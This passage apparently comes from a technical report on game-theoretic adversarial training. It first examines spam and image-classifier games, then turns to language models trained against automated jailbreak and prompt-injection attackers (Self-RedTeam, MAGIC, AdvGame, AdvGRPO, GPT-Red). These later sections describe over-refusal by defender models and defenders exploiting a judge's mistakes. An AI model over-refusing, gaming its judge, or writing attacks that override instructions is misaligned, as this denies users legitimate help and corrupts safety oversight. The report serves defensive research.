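so that when both players take a gradient step at once, the pair $z$ does not move away from $z^*$ to first order. The game $f=xy$ satisfies this with equality. A weak version allows the left side to fall to $-\eta\lVert G(z)\rVert^2$ for some small $\eta$. The first example of Hsieh and colleagues fails the original condition at the origin but satisfies the weak one with $\eta=a$, which fits the finding that extragradient can reach the origin with a fixed step but not with shrinking ones.

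Dong and colleagues construct a new quantity to minimise. They add to $f$ a multiple $\rho$ of the attacker's possible gain from a move, after subtracting a penalty of $p/2$ times the squared distance moved:

$$P(x,y)=f(x,y)+\rho\,\max_{v}\Big[f(x,v)-f(x,y)-\tfrac p2\lVert v-y\rVert^2\Big].$$

With $p$ large enough, the maximisation is concave and easy to solve, and the added term is zero exactly when the attacker's slope is zero. For example, ordinary gradient play spirals towards the origin in the game $f=-x^2+4xy-2y^2$, which equals $x^2-2(x-y)^2$. With $p=8$ and $\rho=6$, the added term is $4(x-y)^2$, so $P=x^2+2(x-y)^2$. This function is convex with its minimum at the origin, so both players can descend it.

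Descending $P$ finds an $\varepsilon$-stationary point of the game in about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, if two conditions hold. Play must stay in a bounded region, and near any point where the attacker's slope is zero, that slope must change in proportion to the distance moved. The second condition holds if the attacker's matrix of second derivatives has no zero eigenvalue at such points, even if they are minima or saddle points for the attacker. The guarantee therefore covers games in which the attacker's slope can be zero at a very poor attack. For example, one regression game with adversarial labels has a stationary point with value 0 where the attacker's best response would give 12.5.

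## Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing as equilibrium finders

Attackers often can't use gradient methods because they have no gradient to follow. A spammer may learn only whether each message got through, and the number that get through changes in jumps. Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing need only the payoff of each attack they try, so some researchers use them to look for equilibria. The hardness results make a fast method for every game unlikely, but these searches could still do well on particular games. The published experiments often don't show whether they do, because the programs stop when the attacker's payoff stops rising, which can happen far from any equilibrium.

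### How the two searches work

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate attacks. In each generation it computes every candidate's payoff, usually called its fitness, and picks candidates at random, favouring fitter ones. It then swaps parts between pairs (crossover) and makes small random changes to the results (mutation).

Simulated annealing keeps one candidate and tries random changes to it. It always accepts a change that raises the payoff. If a change lowers the payoff by $\Delta$, it accepts the change with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is the temperature. A drop of 1 has a 37 per cent chance of acceptance at $T=1$ but only a 0.005 per cent chance at $T=0.1$. The program lowers $T$ as it runs, so the search can leave a poor peak early on but settles later.

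Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992), in *Simulated Annealing*, explain why this can work. If the temperature $T$ stays fixed, and a change from one candidate to another is as likely to be proposed as its reverse, then in the long run the program visits each candidate $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{J(x)/T}$, where $J$ is the payoff. At a low temperature, almost all of that probability lies on the best candidates. But a program that starts cold can take an extremely long time to reach this distribution, so annealing starts hot and cools slowly.

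Genetic algorithms and simulated annealing both search for the maximum of a single function, so the result depends on that function. For a Stackelberg equilibrium with the attacker leading, it must be the attacker's payoff after the defender's best response. Computing that payoff may require training a new model for every candidate attack. It takes less computation to score attacks against the defender's current model and retrain that model once per round. This is alternating best response with an imperfect search on the attacker's side, and it can cycle.

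### A spammer who moves first

*A game theoretical model for adversarial learning* (Liu and Chawla, 2009) makes the spammer the leader. In a simple version of the game, each message has a single score, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 for both spam and legitimate mail. The average for legitimate mail is 9 higher. The filter passes every message that scores above a boundary, which starts halfway between the two averages. The spammer raises every spam score by $u$, and the filter refits by moving its boundary by $w$.

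Let $M(u,w)$ be the share of spam that passes and $L(w)$ the share of legitimate mail that passes. The spammer's and the filter's payoffs are

$$J_A=M(u,w)-\alpha\,\frac{u^2}{4},\qquad J_D=\big(1-M(u,w)\big)+L(w)-\beta\,D(w).$$

The spammer's penalty grows with the distance between the altered spam and the original, and $D(w)$ is a similar penalty for moving the boundary. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how heavily each side is penalised for its moves. The program tries a new shift, refits the filter, and repeats these steps until the spammer's payoff stops rising. Liu and Chawla call this a local search.

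The table lists the equilibria that the program found for various weights. For $\alpha=\beta=0.01$, it gives $u=1.16$ and a spammer payoff of 0.0175.

This report's own calculation from the payoff formulas shows that the reported pair is not a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the spammer, as leader, could get a much higher payoff. If the spammer chooses $u=9$, spam and legitimate mail have identical scores. Any boundary then blocks the same share of each, so the filter gains nothing by moving its boundary and leaves it in place. At that boundary 98.8 per cent of spam passes. The spammer's payoff is $0.988-0.01\times 81/4$, or about 0.79, which is 45 times the 0.0175 in the table.

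The row also doesn't match its weights. With $\alpha=0.01$, the payoff at $u=1.16$ is about 0.024 and keeps rising well beyond there. Setting $\alpha=0.03$ and penalising the filter by $w^2/200$ for moving its boundary reproduces both the shift and the payoff in the row. The next table uses this $\alpha$ and penalty.

| Spammer's shift $u$ | Filter's best reply $w$ | Spam that passes, % | Spammer's payoff |
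|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.012 |
| 1.16 | 0.49 | 2.8 | 0.0175 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 7.6 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 18.3 | −0.005 |
| 8 | 3.28 | 54.4 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 0 | 98.8 | 0.380 |

Even with the higher cost, the payoff at $u=9$ is more than 20 times that of the reported equilibrium. The search stopped at a low local peak. Beyond it, the payoff falls until $u$ is about 5.5 and doesn't return to 0.0175 until $u$ is about 7.3, so a program that tries only nearby shifts stays at the peak.

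A message indistinguishable from legitimate mail may well no longer sell anything, but in this model only $\alpha$ discourages large changes, and it is too small to rule this one out. In the spam game of Brückner and colleagues, convex costs and strong enough penalties avoid the problem by leaving a single equilibrium.

### Attacks on a digit classifier

Chivukula and Liu (2019), in *Adversarial Deep Learning Models with Multiple Adversaries*, apply the same idea to a convolutional neural network, a standard kind of image classifier. The network tells two handwritten digits apart, such as 2 and 8, and the attacker wants it to miss one of them. The attacker leads by choosing a pattern of pixel changes $\delta$ to add to the images. Its payoff is

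$$J_A(\delta,w)=1+\lambda\,\big(1-\text{recall}(w)\big)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2 ,$$

where $w$ now stands for the network's weights and recall is the share of the targeted digit's images that the network recognises. The constant 1 is there to keep the payoff positive. Chivukula and Liu treat the game as constant-sum, so the defender's payoff is a constant minus the attacker's. In most of their tests $\lambda$ is 10.

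The genetic version starts with a population of random patterns and a network trained on unaltered images. In each generation, it picks the pattern with the highest payoff and retrains the network on images altered by that pattern. It then chooses half the population for crossover and mutation. Crossover swaps rectangular patches between patterns, and mutation by default adds a random number between −50 and 50 to randomly chosen pixels. Finally, it scores the new population against the retrained network.

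Each pattern's payoff is therefore its success against a network trained on the previous winner. A Stackelberg leader would instead score each pattern by its success after the network has been retrained on that pattern. So although Chivukula and Liu describe a Stackelberg game, the loop is closer to alternating best response.

They write that the game ends when the attacker's payoff stops rising, with a threshold of 0.0001. The printed algorithm reverses this test, continuing if the new payoff is within 0.0001 of the recorded one and stopping otherwise. The recorded payoff starts at 0, so any first payoff of 0.0001 or more would end the game before any crossover. This is probably a misprint, since the experiments clearly ran for longer. Another printed line rewards the attacker for high recall, which contradicts the payoff formula.

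Even with the test corrected, a payoff that stops rising is weak evidence of an equilibrium. Selection favours the fittest patterns, but crossover and mutation then alter those patterns and leave the rest unchanged, so the program can lose its best attack from one generation to the next. Retraining also changes the network in ways that depend partly on chance. The dataset has about 7,000 images of each digit, so with $\lambda=10$ a single extra mistake raises the payoff by at least 0.0014, which is 14 times the threshold.

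Chivukula and Liu report that the game reaches a Nash equilibrium within 20 generations. This shows at most that the search found no better pattern against the final network.

The annealing version is further from a game. In the printed algorithm, the network trains only once, before the search starts, so the program looks for a good attack on a fixed network and the defender can't respond until the search ends.

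### A test on familiar attacks

In the tests of the genetic algorithm that varied the population size, the attack lowered the network's F1 score (the F-measure used in the spam tests) from 0.79 to 0.60. Retraining on the altered images raised it to 0.75. The results with simulated annealing were broadly similar.

The last figure measures how well the retrained network handles an attack it was trained on. Chivukula and Liu alter the training images with the patterns that the search found, retrain the network on them, and then test it on new images altered with the same patterns. They do not search for a new pattern that defeats the retrained network.

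If the pattern is added only to images of the targeted digit, as the paper's examples suggest, the network could learn to recognise the digit by the pattern. That might explain why some retrained networks scored higher under attack than the original did on unaltered images. For 2 against 8, the original network scored 0.870 on unaltered images and 0.702 under the genetic attack, while the retrained network scored 0.909 under attack.

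In a further experiment, five attackers search independently and the network retrains on all their patterns together. This gives the defender more varied attacks to learn from, but the network is again tested on the patterns it was trained on. The experiments show that the defender could gain by responding to the attack, but they do not measure the other half of exploitability, which is how much the attacker could gain by responding to the retrained network. Chivukula and Liu nevertheless describe that network as immune to adversarial attacks.

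### A new attack on the retrained networks

Two years later, a new attack by some of the same researchers supplied part of the missing test. Chivukula, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, use a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a short list of means and variances and can decode the list back into an image. Their attacker changes the encoded numbers instead of the pixels. With $\delta^\mu$ for the changes to the means and $\delta^\sigma$ for the changes to the variances, its payoff is

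$$J_A=\text{error}(w)-\lambda\big(\lVert\delta^\mu\rVert+\lVert\delta^\sigma\rVert\big).$$

The program improves the means with the variances fixed, then the variances with the means fixed. Chivukula and colleagues call the search within each step simulated annealing, but the printed version has no temperature. After a change that lowers the payoff, the search continues only if the network's error has risen, and it does so at most once for each encoded number. The theorems about annealing therefore don't apply to it.

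The stopping rule again contradicts its description. According to the description, the game continues while the attacker's payoff rises, and a fall signals a Nash equilibrium. The printed algorithm instead reports "Nash equilibrium achieved" when the payoff has just risen and the network's error is above 15 per cent, then exits the loop before the network retrains on the latest attack. This is nearly the opposite of an equilibrium, because the attacker is still improving and the defender hasn't responded.

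The experiments include networks trained on the 2019 manipulations. Under the new attack, those networks had error rates between 26 and 29 per cent on seven pairs of digits. On six of the pairs, this was worse than the error rate of a network with no adversarial training under the same attack. The comparison is not quite fair, because the paper doesn't give the 2019 networks' error on unaltered images, and some of the mistakes may have nothing to do with the attack. Still, the results don't support the idea that the 2019 games ended with a network that no attacker could exploit.

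The retrained network had error rates of only 3.6 to 6.4 per cent on the same digits. But Chivukula and colleagues tested it on the manipulations used to train it, so these figures have the same weakness as the 2019 ones.

### How slowly annealing has to cool

Simulated annealing has a convergence theorem, but this doesn't seem enough to justify treating its answer as a best response. The 2019 program starts at a temperature of 1000 and multiplies it by 0.6 after every 50 candidates until it falls below 5. The printed program doesn't raise the temperature again in later rounds, so it tries 550 candidates in all, across 11 temperatures.

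Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, considers schedules of the form

$$T(t)=\frac{c}{\log(1+t)}$$

after $t$ steps. Define the depth of a poor peak as how far the payoff has to fall along the easiest route from there to a best point. The chance that annealing is at a best point tends to 1 if and only if $c$ is at least $d^*$, the depth of the deepest such peak.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain this intuitively. An attempt to escape from the deepest peak at step $t$ succeeds with probability about $e^{-d^*/T(t)}$, or $(1+t)^{-d^*/c}$ under this schedule. If $c\ge d^*$, the sum of these probabilities over all steps is infinite, and the program will keep escaping however long it runs. If $c$ is smaller, the sum is finite, and the program may eventually stop escaping and remain stuck.

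A schedule of this form that starts at a temperature of 1000 when $t=1$ takes about $2^{200}$ steps, or roughly $10^{60}$, to reach 5. The 2019 program covers the same range in 550 steps.

That comparison overstates the problem in one way, because $c$ can be smaller. With $\lambda=10$ the attacker's payoff can't exceed 11, and if it also stays positive, as Chivukula and Liu intend, no peak is deeper than 11. A schedule with $c=11$ reaches a temperature of 5 in eight steps, but at that temperature the program still accepts a drop of 1 in the payoff with a probability of 82 per cent. Cooling to 0.1, where such a drop becomes rare, would take about $6\times10^{47}$ steps. The 2019 search therefore ends while still moving almost at random. Its answer is roughly the best of 550 tries, which may be a good attack, but the theorem doesn't apply to it.

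In practice, annealing usually uses fast geometric cooling. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis review a large study of this approach on standard optimisation problems, with mixed results. On dividing a graph into two parts, annealing was at best about 5 per cent better than older methods given the same computing time. On the travelling salesman problem, it consistently did worse than the best specialised method. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis also doubt that the theory is much of a guide, because the constants in the bounds are so large that the bounds can't even show that annealing is better than trying every candidate.

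*Simulated annealing from continuum to discretization* (2021) gives a convergence rate for continuous problems that becomes exponentially slow as the number of dimensions grows, and an attack on a 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions. *An improved variant of simulated annealing that converges under fast cooling* (2019) proves that a modified method converges even when the temperature falls exponentially, but only under a condition on the barriers between peaks.

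All these theorems also assume that the function stays the same throughout the search. If the defender retrains between rounds, the function the attacker is searching changes, and a guarantee for any one function doesn't apply to the sequence.

### Restarts and fresh attackers

An easy way to detect a false equilibrium is to repeat the search from different starting points. In the spam game with $\alpha=0.03$, a program that only climbs will reach the high peak near $u=9$ from any start above about 5.5. A random start between 0 and 9 therefore has a 39 per cent chance of success, and the chance that ten independent runs all miss the high peak is less than 1 per cent. If the runs stop at different points, that shows that a stopping point isn't necessarily the best one.

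Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, analyse a more general version for smooth functions. They run $N$ independent noisy searches at a fixed temperature, keep the best point that any of them visits, and finish with plain gradient descent. Let $E$ be slightly more than the largest barrier, $\varepsilon$ the accuracy required and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of failure. Their approximations for the running time are

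$$\text{annealing: } \exp\!\Big(\frac{E\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\Big),\qquad \text{restarts: } N\exp\!\Big(\frac{E\log(1/\delta)}{\eta N}\Big)+O\big(\log(1/\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ measures how close to the optimum a search must get before descent can reach it. If $E=\eta=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the exponent is 46 for annealing and 2.3 for two restarts. Annealing performs badly because it uses the same random process to find the right region and to locate the answer precisely, and the second task requires a very low temperature. Restarts don't remove the difficulty of high dimension, though. Kontoyiannis and Meyn warn that their formulas can hide computational demands that grow rapidly with the number of variables.

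Restarts that agree may all miss the same weakness because they use the same search method, as with the averaged attack on randomised image classifiers. A stronger check is to freeze the final model and attack it with a method not used in training. If the attack succeeds, it gives a lower bound on the model's exploitability. A failed attack is encouraging only to the extent that the attack is known to be strong.

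*A Robust Ensemble Malware Detector Against Powerful Adversaries* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector that combines four simple classifiers. The defender chooses a weight for each classifier, and the attacker chooses a weight for each of several attacks. Both use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results to decide what to try next. Zhuang and colleagues call the outcome an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their evidence is that the detection rate levels off after about 15 rounds, at around 80 per cent on one dataset and above 75 per cent on the other. They don't say how approximate the equilibrium is, although for some games it is easy to compute half of the exploitability, which is how much one of the two players could gain by changing strategy.

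In their formula, the attacker's payoff is a weighted sum of the losses that the individual attacks cause. As in the patrol games, the attacker can therefore do just as well using only its most damaging attack. Testing each listed attack once against the final detector would show exactly how much the attacker could gain from those attacks. The defender's possible gain is harder to calculate, because changing the weights on the classifiers can change the detector's decisions abruptly.

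### Comparison with exact solutions

The best check is to run the search on games whose equilibrium is already known. Żychowski, Gupta and colleagues (2026) do this in *Scalability via Sparsity in Stackelberg Security Games* for patrol-type games in which the defender leads with a mixed strategy. In these games, guards move through a warehouse, teams search for an intruder, or two sides contest control of a computer network. An exact solver finished 150 of the 450 games within the limit of 100 hours per game.

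The ADSO method evolves a switch that includes or excludes each possible patrol, along with the probability of using that patrol. The search stops after 20 generations without improvement or after 100,000 evaluations. It matched the exact payoff to within 0.0001 in 111 of the 150 games. In the other 39, it stopped short of the equilibrium, and only comparison with the exact solver could identify those games.

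The results also depended heavily on the search method. The optimiser CMA-ES, applied directly to the probabilities, matched the exact payoff in only 32 games. It kept about 33 patrols in the mixture, most with tiny probabilities, whereas the optimal mixtures used about 6.

Two older evolutionary methods differ in how they handle the attacker. One checks each patrol strategy against every possible attack, and it solved 88 games. The other evolves a population of attacks alongside the patrols and checks only against that population. It ran much faster on large games but solved 71. It may have solved fewer because the evolving population sometimes lacked the attack that would expose a bad patrol, though the methods also differ in other ways.

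In the zero-sum warehouse games, ADSO computes the attacker's best response once per generation instead of once per candidate. Żychowski and colleagues justify this shortcut with Mądry and colleagues' claim, which Latorre and colleagues refuted. The shortcut can fail when attacks tie, as they often do against an optimal patrol. In practice, average payoffs were almost the same with and without the shortcut, and the program ran about 1.2 times as fast with it.

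They also ran every game 30 times. Of the 111 games that ADSO solved, it found the optimum in every run for 84 and in more than 90 per cent of runs for 97. In 3 games it found the optimum only once, so a single run on one of these games would very probably have produced the wrong patrol.

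## Language models trained against automated attackers

When the defender is a language model, attacks are text, which a second language model can learn to write. The attacker rewrites a seed request, which may be harmful or harmless, as a prompt, and the defender answers it. A judge, usually a third language model, scores the exchange, and reinforcement learning adjusts both players to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training includes harmless seeds because a defender that saw only harmful prompts could win by refusing everything.

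### A game whose equilibrium is safe

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a single model to play both attacker and defender under different instructions, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The defender's payoff is the judge's score and the attacker's is the negative of that score, so the game is zero-sum. In the theoretical version, an unsafe answer scores −1, a refusal 0, and any other safe answer between 0 and 1. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

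Suppose the equilibrium defender answered some prompt $p$ unsafely. The attacker could then send $p$ every time and limit the defender's payoff to −1. Since the equilibrium attacker does at least this well, the defender's equilibrium payoff must also be −1. But a defender that refused everything would get at least 0 against the same attacker. The equilibrium defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

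This argument assumes that the answer to each prompt is fixed, but a language model usually draws its answers at random. With random answers, the same steps show only that the defender's expected payoff on every prompt is at least 0. Suppose the only two prompts are a harmful request, for which only a refusal is safe, and a harmless question, for which a helpful answer is worth 1/2. The attacker always sends the harmful request and the defender always refuses it, so both get 0. If the attacker sent the harmless question instead, the defender would answer it helpfully two thirds of the time and unsafely one third of the time, for an average payoff of 0. Neither side can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, but the defender is not safe.

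Liu and colleagues' training payoffs happen to exclude this case, because they give the defender the same top score for refusing a harmful prompt and for safely answering a harmless one. The defender could in principle get that score on every prompt, so it gets that score at any equilibrium. If it did worse on some prompt, the attacker would have a reason to switch to that prompt.

### What the proof assumes

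The assumption that a safe answer exists is plausible, because the defender can almost always refuse. It is a problem only when Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to their full training objective, which has extra terms for things such as format. They treat these terms as limits on the players' strategies, and one limit they suggest is that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. They say that the theorem still applies unchanged, but its proof relies on a comparison with a defender that refuses everything, which this limit forbids. The proof would instead need a comparison with a defender that refuses only harmful prompts.

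The proof also assumes the attacker can send any prompt. In training, the attacker loses payoff if its prompt doesn't match the seed's harmful or harmless intent, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from the original model. An equilibrium of this narrower game gives no guarantee about prompts that these constraints keep the attacker from sending.

In the theorem, an answer is "safe" if the judge classifies it as safe. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with two judges, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, and the model trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 measures, so the gains don't depend on one judge's quirks. But a model can still learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, and an equilibrium would preserve any mistake that helps the defender.

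As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one, and the convergence proofs for simpler games don't cover large neural networks.

### A best answer to every prompt

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which takes into account that the defender sees the prompt before answering. It requires the players' strategies to be in equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Here this means the defender gives a best answer to every possible prompt, and the attacker chooses the best prompts for itself given those answers. The unsafe equilibrium with two prompts is not subgame-perfect, because the defender could get 1/2 on the harmless question by always answering it helpfully.

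If every prompt has some safe answer worth at least 0, the best answer to each prompt is also worth at least 0. A defender playing a best response gives only best answers, so it never gives an answer worth less than 0, which is how Wen and colleagues define an unsafe one. The argument doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves or on the game being zero-sum. The attacker's job in training is to find prompts that the defender doesn't answer as well as it could.

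MAGIC uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. An ordinary safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks, so Wen and colleagues first train the attacker on examples. They then freeze the attacker and update the defender for a set number of steps, do the reverse, and repeat. This resembles alternating best response, but with partial updates. The defender practises only on prompts from the current attacker, so it is trained towards a best response to that attacker. Subgame perfection also requires good answers to all other prompts, which the defender can produce only by generalising from its training.

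Wen and colleagues trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with MAGIC, using 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seeds. They compared the results with the original models, Self-RedTeam and two defences that operate only while the model is answering. They report that MAGIC defended better than these baselines on single-turn and multi-turn benchmarks without making the model less helpful. By default, Qwen3Guard was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the evaluation could miss errors in its judgements that the defender had learned to exploit. They also compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o.

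### Separate models with different aims

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the game should not be zero-sum. If the attacker makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender scores badly, because gibberish neither helps the user nor deflects a harmful request well. In a zero-sum game, the attacker then scores well. It can therefore win without drawing out a harmful answer, and the defender learns little about safety.

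Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a different goal. On a harmful seed, the defender's payoff rises with how well it deflects the request, and the attacker's rises with how fully the defender complies. On a harmless seed, the goals are swapped. The attacker no longer gains from gibberish, because it counts as neither compliance nor deflection. The judge compares two outputs and picks the better one, which Paulus and colleagues consider more reliable than scoring each output alone.

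They also use two separate models, partly because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is an unsafe defender. Sharing weights also makes it harder to tell whether the game has reached an equilibrium, because the weights can stop changing when the two players' gradients cancel. In the game $f=xy$, if both players had to use the same number $\theta$, the minimiser's step of $-\theta$ and the maximiser's step of $+\theta$ would cancel everywhere, although the only equilibrium is at 0. A large model with different instructions for each role has much more freedom, but its gradients could still cancel in this way.

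Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Each player pays a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for departing from its original model. If the defender could set the probability of every answer $y$ to every prompt $x$ separately, its best strategy would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $R$ is the defender's payoff before the penalty. There is only one such strategy, and the attacker has only one best response to it.

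At this equilibrium, the defender can still answer unsafely, because every answer the original model might give keeps some probability. Suppose the original model answers a prompt unsafely half the time, and the judge prefers the safe answer in three comparisons out of four. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in training, the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to that prompt about once in 59,000 answers.

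The uniqueness argument also assumes that the defender knows whether the seed was harmful, but the defender sees only the prompt. If the same prompt could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best answer depends on how often the attacker's strategy uses that prompt for each, so the argument doesn't hold as stated. The argument also assumes that the defender can set each probability separately, which a neural network can't do.

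### Safety, over-refusal and general ability

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also trains two separate models, alternating every ten steps so that one is frozen while the other trains. Its method, AdvGRPO, first trains the attacker alone against GPT-4.1. In co-training, the defender is rewarded for resisting harmful requests and for answering harmless ones well.

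Three of the papers report results for the same defender, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first four results columns show how often attacks got a harmful answer, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the model answered harmless prompts written to look like attacks, so a decrease means more over-refusal.

| Source | Defender | HarmBench, % | WildJailbreak, % | DAN, % | WildGuardTest, % | Harmless prompts answered, % |
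|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 27.8 | 86.4 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 99.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 16.1 | 48.9 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 97.9 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 100.0 |
| Paulus and colleagues | Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| Paulus and colleagues | AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 94.4 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Original | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 99.2 |
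| Bullwinkel and colleagues | AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1 | 31.7 | 25.7 | 2.0 | 95.6 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7 | 21.2 | 24.0 | 1.7 | 88.8 |

The original model's scores differ a lot between papers, at least partly because the papers use different judges, so only rows from the same paper are comparable. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their own scores with those published by Paulus and colleagues, and say that AdvGRPO matches AdvGame on HarmBench. Both defenders score 4.7 per cent, but the original model scored 18.8 in one paper and 31.6 in the other. AdvGRPO also appears to lead on XSTest, another test of over-refusal, where its defenders answered 94 to 96 per cent of the harmless prompts, against 81 per cent for AdvGame, but the original model's score was also 13 points higher in the AdvGRPO paper.

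Liu and colleagues trained five models. The share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 87 to 54 per cent for the smallest Qwen model (3 billion parameters) and from 74 to 37 per cent for the largest (14 billion). It fell from 68 to 21 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99 to 24 per cent for a copy of Llama without its safety training.

Over-refusal was more of a problem for Llama than for Qwen. After AdvGame training, Llama answered 69.9 per cent of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, down from 98.8 per cent. Paulus and colleagues attribute the drop to a weaker attacker that produced too few convincing harmless prompts. When Llama was trained with Self-RedTeam without a private reasoning step, its rate of harmful answers on WildGuardTest fell to 0.4 per cent, but it answered only 52.8 per cent of the harmless prompts. With the full method, it answered 93.6 per cent of them, and its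 rate of harmful answers was 9.4 per cent.

The Qwen 7B model's general knowledge hardly changed under any of the three methods, with its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, staying within half a point of the original. Instruction following was less stable. On the IFEval test, Self-RedTeam lowered the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction from 74 to 68 per cent for Qwen 7B and from 77 to 69 per cent for Llama. AdvGame kept Qwen's score on IFBench, a similar test, at about 30 per cent and raised its score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, from 55.5 to 61.3.

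### How much the adaptive attacker adds

These improvements could come mostly from practice on attacks, even if the attacker doesn't adapt. Paulus and colleagues tested this by training the attacker to produce the right format but not to attack better.

| AdvGame variant | HarmBench, % | WildJailbreak, % | DAN, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker does not improve | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
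| Judge scores outputs one at a time | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Even with an attacker that didn't improve, the defender kept more than 80 per cent of the full method's improvement on each benchmark. An adaptive attacker helped, but less than either the comparison judge or generating the training text from a running average of each model's weights. This average smooths out recent changes, but unlike the average in fictitious play, it is not a mixture of past strategies.

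Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of prompts. When both methods included extra practice on ordinary requests, self-play lowered the Qwen 7B model's harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 56.6 to 48.9 per cent but made almost no difference on HarmBench or DAN. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, so the gain appeared on the benchmark closest to the training data. Without the extra practice, self-play did clearly better on all three benchmarks, but both methods made the model much worse at answering ordinary requests.

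### Flat curves

In Self-RedTeam, the defender's rate of safe answers levelled off near 100 per cent during training, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that training was approaching the safe region their theorem predicts. But the learning rate fell throughout, to about a third of its starting value when training stopped at step 200, and smaller updates flatten a curve whether or not the players are near an equilibrium.

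Bullwinkel and colleagues report that rewards fluctuated as the two sides adapted, then converged after around 500 steps. But the attacker had narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests, and two methods meant to keep its outputs varied did not solve the problem. As with the genetic searches, the rewards may have levelled off because the attacker had stopped exploring. Its lack of variety may also explain why the defender still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the DAN prompts, which differ from the attacks it had trained on.

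They also shortened the frozen phases from ten steps to one and ran each version with three random seeds. The average rate of harmful answers rose from 4.9 to 6.0 per cent on HarmBench and from 22.9 to 28.2 per cent on DAN, but runs of the same version varied by about as much. There is no clear sign here of the effect seen in the linear classifier game, where longer refits against a frozen attack made the swings wider. The version with ten-step phases was about as safe as the main model after only 300 steps, so a safe defender does not seem to depend on the curves having levelled off.

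The judge can also make reward curves misleading. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score outputs one at a time, both players' validation rewards looked better than when it compared them in pairs, but harmful answers on HarmBench tripled. They suspect the models were exploiting the judge.

### GPT-Red

At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) applied self-play at a much larger scale in *GPT-Red*. Most of their work concerns prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, is meant to override a model's instructions. The attacker is rewarded for valid attacks that succeed, and the defender for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Training the final attacker, GPT-Red, took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models.

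In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose as it found new strategies and fell as the defender learned to resist them. Wallace and colleagues call these dynamics healthy. The repeated rises and falls show that both sides were learning, but they are not evidence of an equilibrium.

To check whether the attacker was making lasting progress, they tested saved versions of it against earlier and later defenders. Later attackers almost always did better against every defender. If play had been cycling, as in rock-paper-scissors, some later attackers should have done worse against old defenders. This counts against simple cycling, but also suggests the attacker was still improving at the end.

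They also trained defenders against two frozen attackers, one of which could test its attacks on the defender and revise them. The defender that trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but was worse against others.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though both sides were learning. Adding many defenders with different strengths encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. In one demonstration, the attacker trained against nine frozen defenders, and the attacks it found for one often failed against others. Training against such a mixture resembles playing against an average of past opponents, but the aim was variety, and Wallace and colleagues do not claim the mixture is an equilibrium.

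OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. In tests with held-out attacks and scenarios, the model's rate of resisting attacks rose above 50 per cent, reaching 89 per cent on the best test. It also resisted every human-written attack in a public competition dataset, apart from one that the grader wrongly counted as a success. It resisted one difficult class of direct attacks 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.1, which wasn't trained against GPT-Red. The main results don't show how much over-refusal or general ability changed.

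### Attacks on the finished defender

Held-out attacks aren't adapted to the new defender, so developing new attacks against the finished model is again the stronger test. The papers differ in when training ended and what tests followed.

| Method | When training stopped | Attacks on the finished defender |
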